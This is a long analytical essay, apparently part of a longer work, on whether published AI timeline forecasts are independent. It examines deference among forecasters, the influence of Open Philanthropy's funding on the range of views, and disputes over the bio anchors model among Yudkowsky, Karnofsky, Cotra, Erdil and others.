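The EA Forum post also launched a survey, which 91 users of the forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022. Respondents named whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The two most frequent answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the general pattern.

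The organizers thought some of these people's views were highly correlated because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so the organizers also tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report as one cluster.

Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents weren't a representative sample even of forum users. The survey also didn't measure how far respondents shifted their own timelines towards those of the people they named. Most respondents presumably don't publish forecasts, so the survey is better evidence about people who read timeline forecasts than about the few forecasts that reviews include.

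Deference may be more concentrated than the survey answers indicate. The organizers suspected that some of the less frequently named people defer to the most popular ones. They also suggested that people with their own views may have been more eager to respond, because having such views is seen as cool. A reader agreed and added that people may avoid admitting, even in an anonymous survey, that they have no view of their own.

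One LessWrong user thought they might have answered "inside view", meaning their own impression. They said this view really came partly from confusion and disagreement with other people's methods, and partly from intuitions picked up from the people around them. They knew that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo had said five or seven years, and "the vibes have trickled down to me". They would have given those forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows how somebody can sincerely report an independent view that still depends on two famous forecasts.

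Forecasts can also become correlated when forecasters distrust the same critics. A commenter on the original post called this "anti-deference". If forecasters respond to the doubts of Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, by expecting AGI sooner, their errors will be correlated even though none of them copied anyone.

### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Members of Metaculus and Samotsvety could read the main models before making their forecasts. The two groups together received 63% of Epoch's judgment weight, and they look less dependent on any one forecaster because each combines the answers of several people. Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020 with a working model in Python, linked to a forecasting platform where readers could see the numbers other people had chosen for its inputs. Samotsvety made its first published AGI forecasts two years later. Members of both groups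 could therefore have copied from earlier work, though this doesn't show that any of them did.

Samotsvety members discussed a report on AI systems that seek power before they made their forecasts. Lifland had expected a lot of skepticism from his colleagues, but nearly all of them put the chance that such systems would disempower humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. He changed his own view somewhat in response. By Barnett's test he was right to, because he hadn't been able to predict the agreement. But his colleagues had discussed the same report together, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if they had formed their views separately.

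Their September 2022 post gave no reasons for the forecasts, because the members were short of time. Readers therefore can't tell from it which timeline models the members used or how much they relied on Cotra. Lifland also calculated a separate forecast for members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined the group. This helps to check for bias from involvement in the movement, but if those members had read the same reports as everyone else, they could still share the reports' mistakes.

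The origin of a Metaculus median is even harder to trace. The median summarises contributors' forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they worked them out themselves, took them from Cotra's report or moved them towards the number already on the page.

### Why deferring can still be sensible

Someone who has only an afternoon to spend on the question will probably get closer to the truth by adopting the date of a person who has studied it for years than by working out their own. In the earlier example, suppose the first forecaster is right 80% of the time and everyone else 70%. Even a follower whose own evidence disagrees should copy her, because her evidence is stronger, and copying raises each follower's chance of being right from 70% to 80%.

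The group is now right only 80% of the time, while the majority of a hundred independent forecasters would almost always be right. Suppose everyone after the first person is equally well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less well informed than the others than if she is slightly better informed. When she is less well informed, the second person relies on his own evidence, and later people learn from his choice.

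One commenter on the EA Forum post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach a certain milestone, but hardly any could explain why. The commenter asked further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. Those who deferred were right to do so, but anyone who treated their opinions as independent was counting one person's judgment a dozen times.

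Deference loses the group more information when the people deferring have evidence of their own. A forum user who has skimmed one report has little, and their independent guess might be mostly noise. The loss is greater when someone who tests AI systems or designs chips moves a forecast towards a famous date. Deference is therefore easy to defend for most readers, but much harder to defend when the people whose forecasts reviewers combine don't report it.

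### Reporting deference

Forecasters who defer to others can avoid double counting by saying whom they rely on. The EA Forum post suggests saying "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", for example, or explaining that one spent 30 minutes putting numbers into bio anchors and doesn't know whether its assumptions are right. It also recommends asking other people how they reached their dates.

Groups can collect everyone's estimate before any discussion. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that estimates made without social influence are valuable, and the cascade model also supports revealing a first batch of choices all at once. Since Becker found that people's estimates often improve after they see others' answers, it makes sense to publish both the first and revised estimates.

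Individual forecasters can publish a forecast that leaves out deference to others, and still use their all-things-considered view for their own decisions. This removes much of the conflict between what is good for the individual and what is good for the group. Some conflict remains, because an impression formed after years of conversation with other forecasters is never fully separate from their views.

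The evidence that forecasters defer to one another is patchy. In the comments on the post, one reader listed people who had recently changed their timelines, including one who had moved to a later date. Another reader had spent a year asking people whom they were deferring to. Most gave no answer or said only that a lot of people were saying it.

More recently, an EA Forum commenter who put a 50% chance on AI fully automating AI research within five years said they usually state probabilities close to their own view to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account would make their distribution a bit wider and its median later, though they found it hard to separate the two views completely. The forecast without deference is more useful to a reviewer combining forecasts, because the other already includes some of the forecasts it would be averaged with.

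## What a dominant funder does to the range of views

Forecasters may follow a funder's views, right or wrong, because the funder decides who gets paid. Open Philanthropy could have narrowed the range of published timelines in four ways, even if every forecaster honestly reported what they believed.

| Effect | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | The funder backs forecasters whose methods its staff already find convincing, so those forecasters publish more | Funded forecasters held the same views before their first grant, and rejected applicants held different ones |
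| Choosing questions | The funder pays for some kinds of research and not for others | Competent people proposed other approaches and nobody paid for them |
| Anticipation | Applicants guess what the funder wants and lean towards it | Forecasts move towards the funder's after people apply, or private forecasts differ from published ones |
| Lent reputation | Readers trust a result more because a respected funder published it or paid for it | Readers give the same argument less weight when it comes without the funder's name |

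### Choosing whom to fund

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, show how a funder can bias a whole field without changing anybody's mind. Their historical case is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Because irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, some cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured only whether the heartbeat improved, which takes days or weeks.

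Drug companies paid for the quicker method. Morganroth used their money to publish many papers, and he later chaired a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle noticed possibly deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies canceled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomized trial found that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

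Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after the companies hired him. They had picked him for his views, so he could truthfully say that their money hadn't changed them.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which money can't corrupt anyone. Twenty researchers choose between treatment A, which works 50% of the time, and treatment B, which works 45% of the time. Each tests whichever treatment currently looks better, shares the results and updates by Bayes' rule. Their methods differ, and some make B look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of a remaining researcher, most often one who runs many trials. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favors B.

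Suppose each of twenty researchers runs 75 trials a round, and the company pays five of them to run 100 more each. Those five are a quarter of the researchers but now run 44% of the trials, so 44% of newcomers will copy their methods. In the simulations, even small payments made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger payments made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, the company couldn't favor one method over another, and its money did no harm.

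AI forecasting could work the same way. If a funder's staff find models based on computing power more convincing, they will hire people to build them and pay for the data they need. Young researchers will learn that approach, and a reviewer a few years later will find it the best developed. This could explain why Epoch's staff gave half of the model weight to biological anchors, but the approach being better than its rivals would explain it equally well.

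To tell these apart, we would need to compare the forecasters Open Philanthropy funded with those it turned down. Outsiders can't do this because public grant records don't list rejections. They can see that the foundation didn't choose people by the dates they forecast, since it employed both Cotra and Davidson, whose 2020 and 2021 reports had medians at least 50 years apart. It is harder to rule out that the foundation selected people by method, or by a style of argument its staff liked.

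### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favorable results about 27% more often than those without such sponsorship, and favorable conclusions about 34% more often.

Nobody can repeat that comparison for AI timelines yet, because few people with no link to the network have written detailed timeline models. The reviewers of drug studies had plenty of unsponsored work to compare with. Doctors also eventually learned from a trial that the heart drugs killed patients. The corresponding test of a timeline is the arrival of AGI, or a long wait without it.

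The motive also differs, because a drug company has an obvious interest in one answer. Open Philanthropy had no product whose sales depended on the date of AGI, and its critics disagree about whether it would have preferred an early date or a late one. That removes the simplest reason to expect bias, but funders without a product can still narrow the range of views in a field. Katzav and Vaesen, in *The NSF and the Rise of Value-Free Philosophies of Science*, argue that philosophers of one school used an important funding body to marginalize other schools, and that this affected how the philosophy of science developed. The interest in such cases is intellectual, in that people who believe in an approach fund others who believe in it, usually without thinking they are doing anything wrong.

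### Choosing what to study

A dominant funder can also leave good ideas unexplored because its reviewers can't judge them. Avin simulates this in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* with a hilly map, where each square is a possible research project and its height is the project's value. Researchers hold grants for two to seven years, collect the value of their square when they finish, and then apply to move to the best adjacent square. Newcomers apply to start on random squares. About one application in five succeeds.

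Avin compared several ways of choosing among the applicants, including peer review and a lottery. Under peer review, the funder picks the most valuable projects but can judge only those within two squares of one already tried. Under a lottery, the funder picks projects at random. On large maps, the lottery produced significantly more valuable research over 50 simulated years, because under peer review the funder kept choosing projects on familiar hills.

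Splitting the money between peer review for familiar projects and a lottery for unfamiliar ones also did well. This mixture kept its advantage over peer review alone even when reviewers could see four or five squares away. But if the funder could see the whole map, choosing on merit did best. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, a later paper on the same question, interprets Avin as concluding that a combination of peer review and lottery is the most productive system.

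The result therefore depends on how short-sighted real reviewers are. Avin's evidence is a study of grant proposals in which reviewers gave the highest scores when about half of a proposal's key terms were new to the literature. Scores fell steeply once more than 70% were new.

Open Philanthropy was probably not so short-sighted. The analyses that Karnofsky relied on in 2021 included neuroscience, probability theory and the long-run growth of the world economy, and the foundation later paid for forecasting tournaments and a public forecasting website, which is a wide range for one funder. Avin's simulation also leaves out discussion between researchers, which matters here, and it adds up the value of their discoveries without measuring whether they come to agree on something false. It gives a reason to expect gaps in what people study, but not to expect the forecast dates to be wrong in a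 particular direction.

### Yudkowsky's charge

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of basing its funding on a bad forecast. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he said that the foundation had believed AGI was about 30 years away, had reached that view by invalid reasoning, and had promoted it at the expense of views he considered saner. He made a similar charge about its estimates of the danger from AI, which he thought were far too low. He recalled the foundation's staff telling him in person that views like Cotra's would determine whether his own institute, MIRI, got funding.

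Yudkowsky asked readers to prove him wrong. He wanted evidence from before the release of ChatGPT that people who forecast earlier dates had real power over substantial grants, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind earlier dates. Showing that staff had argued about timelines, or that the foundation had invited dissenters to give talks, wouldn't be enough. This is a fair test, because people can argue freely in an organization without ever changing its decisions.

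The AI safety researcher who defended bio anchors in the same thread agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a reasonable summary of the foundation's position around 2020, though it left out a lot of detail. But he denied that this position had made much difference to grants for technical research. He argued that people nearly always prefer to act on the scenarios where AI comes early, which are easier to influence.

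Suppose a funder thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that a grant made now will do five times as much good if AGI arrives by then. The early case adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the grant's expected value, and the later case adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. More than half of the expected value comes from the early case, which the funder thinks probably won't happen, so a foundation's median date for AGI is a poor guide to what it pays for.

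Another commenter had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money had in fact gone to work aimed at AI arriving in less than 30 years. This commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a more than 10% chance of AI arriving within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked the cause. The commenter said that only some of these claims came with evidence.

Karnofsky also replied, saying that while he oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what it should do if it had ten, five or three years. He thought a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He conceded that his 2021 timelines might count as bad, and he now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031. But he believes that doing what the people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have led to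 worse grants. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less effort on policy, and he remembers a fairly common feeling that the foundation should give out money as fast as it could.

These are the recollections of people who were involved or close by, and nobody checked the grants one by one. They also don't quite meet Yudkowsky's test, since planning for an early date is different from giving control of a budget to someone who expects one. Yudkowsky answered that researchers who take money on the understanding that AI is probably far away tend to write papers that do more harm than good. That may be true, but it concerns the quality of the research and no longer which dates guided the funding.

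The dispute also differs from the question of independence in a more important way. Yudkowsky's main charge is that a forecast influenced how the foundation spent its money. For funding to make forecasts correlated, it would have to have affected the forecasts themselves. The foundation could have based every technical grant on Cotra's date without changing anyone else's date by even a year.

### Guessing what the funder wants

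Yudkowsky thinks money influenced beliefs through a mixture of selection and researchers' unspoken knowledge of who pays them. He says he can't estimate how much each contributed.

The best anecdote on the other side comes from the researcher who accepted the 30-year summary. He once worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded. When he asked somebody from the foundation what they believed on some question, they declined to answer because they didn't want grantees adjusting their views to match the funder's. He found this frustrating and argued with them. The story shows that at least one staff member took the danger seriously, but it is a single conversation, and the researcher allows that grantees may have conformed anyway.

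Once the foundation's staff had published their views, keeping quiet about them in private could achieve little. By the end of 2021 anyone could read Cotra's and Karnofsky's medians, and Karnofsky had also described which other forecasts he could understand. He could sympathize with somebody who gave transformative AI a 40% or 50% chance by 2036, but would struggle to understand a figure below 10% or above 50%. For 2060 his range was 25% to 75%. Being open about uncertainty is good practice for a forecaster, but Karnofsky also oversaw grants, so applicants could see from his ranges which answers would seem sensible to him.

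It is unknown whether any applicant adjusted a forecast as a result. Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had done something like this. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than the foundation's staff did, so if they were trying to please the foundation, they had moved their forecasts the wrong way. Yudkowsky answered that the foundation may secretly have wanted forecasters to disagree with it by predicting later dates, and he cited the prizes in its later essay contest. The commenter responded that one could just as easily claim the opposite, that the foundation wanted more extreme forecasts to make its own look moderate.

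The commenter has the stronger argument. If a theory of bias can explain forecasts that are earlier than the funder's, later or the same, the forecasts can't be evidence for it. The timing also gives Yudkowsky's argument little support, because the institute received its large grants after the tournament's forecasts were made. A useful test would track the same people's forecasts from before they applied for funding until after they received it, but nobody seems to have collected that data.

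### Reputation, and what stayed private

The same researcher acknowledges that many people deferred to Open Philanthropy's views. He guesses that they did so more because its staff had a reputation as good thinkers than because the staff controlled grants, and he sees similar deference to Yudkowsky among Yudkowsky's readers. If he is right, a respected institute with no grants to give would have had much the same influence.

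Money still helped to build the reputation. It paid for reports that took over a year to write and for a long outside review, in which some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, according to *Where AI forecasting stands today*. Few people writing about timelines in their spare time could have arranged anything similar, so their work would have looked less serious even where their arguments were as good.

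Replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that it was somewhat confounding for the reports' authors to work at a big funder. He considered this a minor problem compared with the benefit of having the arguments set out in such detail. Yudkowsky replied that the authors were earnest but hadn't realized how hard it is to form beliefs that aren't influenced by what funders and friends approve of.

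Yudkowsky also fears that a moderate forecast from a respectable source can do harm by crowding out an urgent one. He imagines passengers on a sinking ship who are starting to listen to a warning, until a man in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance of the ship sinking within the week. The harm depends on what the passengers would have done without him. Yudkowsky thinks the foundation imagined that even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without it, and he doubts this. A commenter replied that winning respect for MIRI was never one of the foundation's core aims. The commenter also thought the comparison unfair because, to match the foundation, the man in the suit would have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink sooner.

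There is better evidence that the published forecasts were later than what many people privately believed. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to the foundation's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around the foundation generally expected it earlier than forecast in Cotra's report. Toby Ord, another philosopher, reported an exercise he ran in 2017 in which eight members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including himself, each drew a probability curve without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

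The literature published by 2021 contained little trace of this. One commenter gave a reason for the silence, describing a private talk they attended in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep that confidential, because they worried that other people would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without concluding that it was dangerous.

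The published range can also narrow in a fifth way, which doesn't depend on funding. If people with early dates keep them private because they think publicity is risky, reviews will be biased towards later dates, however carefully the reviewers choose their weights. The evidence for this is one unnamed person's memory of one talk, so it can't show how common the practice was.

Davidson's takeoff model, which gave an earlier date than bio anchors, came out two months after ChatGPT, and a cynic might think that the foundation had held it back until early dates became respectable. Someone who did much of the engineering for the report replied that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that an essentially final version was ready well before ChatGPT. Davidson spent the intervening year adding features, checking the results and answering feedback. That is a convincing defence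 of the foundation's motives, but it also means that slow, careful review kept a new argument for earlier dates unpublished for about a year while the field was moving fast.

### The charge that money rewards alarm

Other critics make the reverse accusation. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that people who receive salaries or grants for raising fears about AI have a financial interest in those fears. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in *First Monday* by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other, and counts AI forecasting and prize competitions among the places where this happens. For timelines, the worry is that early dates attract recruits and donations, and the donations then pay for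 more forecasts by people who already find early dates plausible.

Open Philanthropy made AI a high priority partly because Karnofsky thought it might transform the world within 20 years. Someone who is sure that AGI is centuries away has little reason to apply for a job forecasting it, and a donor worried about AI has little reason to fund them. Paid forecasters will therefore include too many people who find the subject urgent, even if every grant decision is fair.

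Open Philanthropy's grants don't support the stronger claim that it paid for early dates. One of its own reports put the median date after 2100, and it gave large sums to the institute whose superforecasters gave some of the latest dates. Other donors paid for most of the AI Futures Project's work, including the best-known forecast of AGI within a few years. Those donors may well reward alarming forecasts, but that concern is separate from Open Philanthropy's influence.

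Early dates probably help forecasters attract attention more than they help them win grants, so forecasters who want readers have a reason to name a nearby year whoever funds them. Yudkowsky criticized the title of the scenario *AI 2027* for giving up future credibility for short-term gains. A co-author replied that the team had surveyed its members on the name, and that in hindsight *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. Another commenter defended the published title because the alternatives would have attracted less attention.

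The same funding pattern could explain both accusations. A funder that cares about AI risk will rarely support people who think AGI is centuries away, and if it also cares about its standing with academics, it will be wary of people who expect AGI within five years. Forecasts in between would then get most of the money and prestige, which would look like complacency to Yudkowsky and alarmism to Andreessen. If something like this happened, the published dates were too close together, and a reader should widen the range at both ends without moving its middle. The fairly narrow band of forecasts that Karnofsky found understandable for 2036 is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence about a whole field.

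### Disclosed interests and other donors

Most of the relevant interests are known because the people and organizations involved disclosed them, including Karnofsky, Epoch and METR. Yudkowsky wrote as the founder of an institute that had sought funding from Open Philanthropy.

Public grant records don't capture everything. One commenter in the thread believed that Jacob Steinhardt, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had commissioned a set of AI forecasts without its money, because a search of its grants for his name and university had found nothing. Steinhardt replied that the foundation had funded the forecasts, probably by paying the forecasting company Hypermind directly. The forecasts it paid for badly underestimated AI progress. The example also suggests that any count of Open Philanthropy's links to forecasters, including one based on its grant database, is likely to be too low.

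Funding has become more varied since then, but unevenly. METR and the AI Futures Project, which produced much of the most influential work of 2025 and 2026, get most of their support from sources other than Coefficient Giving. Epoch, however, became slightly more dependent on Coefficient Giving with its October 2026 award. Coefficient Giving now also advises donors other than Good Ventures, which spreads the cost of its grants more widely, but the same staff still largely decide whom to fund.

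Even a donor who makes separate decisions may not add much independence. Holman and Bruner added a neutral public funder to their simulation. When it supported the most productive researchers, it made the bias worse, because the company's money had already raised the output of the researchers the company favored. A public grant required 75 trials a round, so a researcher who ran 60 of their own would qualify if the company paid for another 20, but not otherwise. When the public funder ignored the trials that the company had paid for, its grants made the community significantly more accurate.

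A new donor who looks for the forecasting group with the best record will quite likely choose Epoch, and Coefficient Giving funded most of the work behind that record. To fund forecasts with different sources of error, the donor would have to consider what applicants could do before anyone funded them, or set aside some money for methods no existing funder has supported.

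## Disagreement inside the network

Members of the network published dates decades apart, attacked one another's methods by name and sometimes changed their minds. Defenders of the forecasts often cite this record to answer the charge of groupthink. Whether the disagreements make the forecasts independent depends on what the forecasters argued about and what they all took for granted.

### How far apart the dates were

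The eight medians from Toby Ord's 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute spanned 55 years, but five of them fell between 2032 and 2035. Leaving out the 2079 forecast cuts the standard deviation from about 16 years to about 8.

The participants could not copy one another during the exercise, but they could have influenced one another beforehand. Someone who remembered the period said that a couple of leading AI safety researchers had been arguing for five-year timelines, and that DeepMind's Go-playing programs had frightened people. Colleagues who had heard the same arguments and news could each have settled on the mid-2030s separately.

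In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest for the best challenges to its views on AI. The judges' own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. If the chance were the same every year, 45% over 20 years would imply a median of about 2046, and 10% would imply about 2155. A constant yearly chance is unrealistic, but the calculation shows how much the judges disagreed. Even so, every estimate was below 50%, so all of the judges' medians were later than 2043 and will have been too late if AGI arrives in the 2030s.

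Epoch's staff disagreed widely too. In March 2025 the two researchers with its longest and shortest timelines, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, debated for four hours on its podcast. Their timelines for key milestones differed by a factor of two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). Epoch AI now lists both men as former employees, so the range among its current staff may differ.

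The AI Futures Project's latest dates for automated coding, 2029 and 2031, are closer together. Some of the apparent disagreement about *AI 2027* comes from different readings of its date. One member of the team described 2027 as roughly the mode, the single most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to give the timeline it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. The two can differ by years because most forecasters leave some chance of a very long wait, which moves the median later without moving the mode.

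### Yudkowsky's attack on bio anchors

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021) is the best-known attack on bio anchors. It is an invented dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and then with Open Philanthropy. He was a hostile critic but still part of the network, because his institute, MIRI, had received an Open Philanthropy grant.

He mainly argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would take given that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third, and ignorance of any one is enough to ruin the forecast.

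Yudkowsky gives the example of Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but AGI didn't follow. Cotra could reply that Moravec left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky answers that nobody in 1988 could have known that AI would come to need an enormous separate training phase, and that Cotra's model would likewise fail to account for the next change of method.

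He also compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He sees no reason to expect them to use computation alike, so he thinks the brain and evolution figures are almost no help in estimating how much computation the first AGI will need.

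Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate based on today's methods will predictably be too high, because the least computing power known to be enough to build a mind tends to fall as knowledge accumulates. He applied Cotra's allowance for such progress to the past, where it implied that researchers in 2021 were only about 50 times more efficient than in 2006. He found this absurd, because it meant that methods from before the deep-learning boom should have matched any modern system if given 50 times the computing power.

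Finally, he suspected that Cotra had tuned the answer to look reasonable. Citing Platt's Law, he said he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" produced a median about 30 years away. He had no evidence that she had done this, but was suspicious because her forecast resembled earlier ones and the inputs could be set so freely.

### What Karnofsky and Alexander replied

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She didn't assume that deep learning would produce transformative AI. She argued that once somebody can afford the expensive route, AI will probably arrive by that route or a cheaper one. Her calculation therefore gives a rough latest date for AI, but she treated it as a central estimate because she thought other considerations, including a general burden of proof, favored a later date.

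This reply works only if the expensive route would succeed. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and guessed that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design probably would work, given decades of further improvements. This was a real disagreement about AI, and the evidence so far favors Karnofsky. In 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the scaling trends had mostly held and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared.

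Karnofsky also denied that the model forced anyone towards 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at 15 years or less. He didn't mind the comparison with Moravec, because he thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive next to the usual assumption that AI was nowhere close.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He reported that Matthew Barnett had drawn a trend line through past AI forecasts, and that it predicted a date more than 30 years out for Cotra. When Barnett dropped forecasts later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years out, compared with Cotra's 32. The past forecasts therefore fit Platt's Law only loosely.

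Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's objections persuasive: that biological figures may be the wrong comparison, and that methods may change abruptly. But he was also impressed by a reply from Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI. Shulman argued that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and that more computing power helps researchers discover better methods. If so, a forecaster can reasonably use computing power as the main input without knowing which methods will come next.

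Alexander hardly changed his mind. His own estimate was already roughly the average of the Metaculus forecast (2040s) and the AI Impacts survey (2060s), and Cotra's date fell between the two. He had earlier counted her agreement with everyone else in her favor. Yudkowsky's attack made him ask whether all these forecasters had adjusted their numbers towards the same respectable date, but he didn't settle the question.

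The two sides still agreed on much. Yudkowsky accepted that AGI would arrive when growing computing power met a falling requirement, but he disputed claims to know when that would happen. He expected AGI well before 2050, while Karnofsky's median was around 2060. Neither thought AGI was probably centuries away, so the debate did little to test the assumption that it was decades away.

The participants also came close to finding the model's worst mistake. Yudkowsky's test implied that methods were improving much faster than Cotra assumed. In the comments, Paul Christiano compared old and new chess programs. Modern methods would have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold. But methods mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because old programs barely improve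 when given more computing power. Cotra had not accounted for this in her figure for algorithmic progress, and Davidson repeated her mistake in his model a year after this exchange.

### Four years, 13 or 40

In 2023 Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Erdil of Epoch held a three-hour written discussion, published as *AI Timelines*. Each gave a median estimate of how many years it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

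Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Cotra's model and Davidson's extension of it. Kokotajlo thought training would take far less computation than Cotra did, because he expected AI to learn long tasks mostly by practicing short ones. He also thought transformative AI would probably arrive while companies could still scale up simply by buying more of the chips already available, whereas Cotra thought it would probably come later. She had also noticed that useful products were taking longer to appear than she had expected. Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about how quickly companies would act, but thought this moved his forecast by only a few years.

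Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and say that a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have given roughly Cotra's date. If the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Nearly all of the 27-year gap between their forecasts came from how much he trusted a framework they both used.

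An example with invented numbers shows how this affects their errors. Suppose the framework gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, and Erdil gives 10% if the framework is wrong. In this example, Cotra trusts the framework fully and says 50%, while Erdil trusts it halfway and says 30%. If correcting a growth rate raises the framework's answer to 70%, Cotra moves to 70% and Erdil to 40%. The old growth rate had made both forecasts too low, Cotra's by 20 points and Erdil's by 10, even though their published medians were decades apart.

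All three also said they would forecast AGI substantially earlier if AI became much better at transfer learning (using what it learned in one task to master another quickly). They disagreed about how soon that would happen and how much it mattered.

### Erdil against his colleagues

By April 2025, Erdil's median forecast for automating all remote work had fallen to about 20 years. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) wrote that many others at Epoch expected it much sooner, and explained where he disagreed with people who had shorter timelines.

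Erdil first disagreed about which trend to extend. He estimated that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely, and calculated that the annual revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that amount in seven or eight years at its recent growth rate. But he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue.

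A simplified version of the calculation shows how much that 30% matters. Suppose revenue must double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. The total is seven years with no slowdown, about 10 if growth slows by 10% after each doubling, 15 if it slows by 20%, and 26 if it slows by 30%. In this version, a mild slowdown doesn't produce a multi-decade timeline, although Erdil wrote that any slowdown at all would.

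Erdil's evidence for a slowdown was that Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown linearly rather than exponentially since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. Growth has since sped up. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $96.2 billion. Annualized revenue therefore rose by almost $200 billion, whereas the linear trend would have added $80 billion. This is evidence against the linear trend, which Erdil himself had called too pessimistic. It is so far only weak evidence against his preferred forecast, because the first doubling takes about a year whether or not growth slows afterwards.

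The second disagreement was about whether AI could speed up its own development by writing better software alone. Many forecasts of AGI within a few years depend on this. Erdil thought researchers' work was messier than coding tests suggest, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit progress. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments on this point were "not very strong".

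Erdil also doubted that AI would do remote work much more cheaply than people. He expected AI systems to need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers they replaced. Assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second for each brain, he calculated that spending $10 trillion a year on data centers would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years' time. He considered 20 years a reasonable default estimate for when AI work would overtake human work in economic importance.

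This is another biological anchor, from one of the network's leading skeptics about short timelines. If Yudkowsky was right that we can't learn anything from brains about how much computation AI needs, this part of Erdil's case fails along with Cotra's. Erdil's revenue argument would be unaffected, since it doesn't involve brains. Erdil also agreed with his opponents that AI would probably cause explosive economic growth eventually. He thought the growth would start only after AI had automated much of the economy, whereas they expected AI research to speed up first.

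### How a wide spread can hide a shared mistake

Disagreement reveals only the personal part of forecasters' errors, not the part they share. In this made-up example, AGI arrives in 2040.

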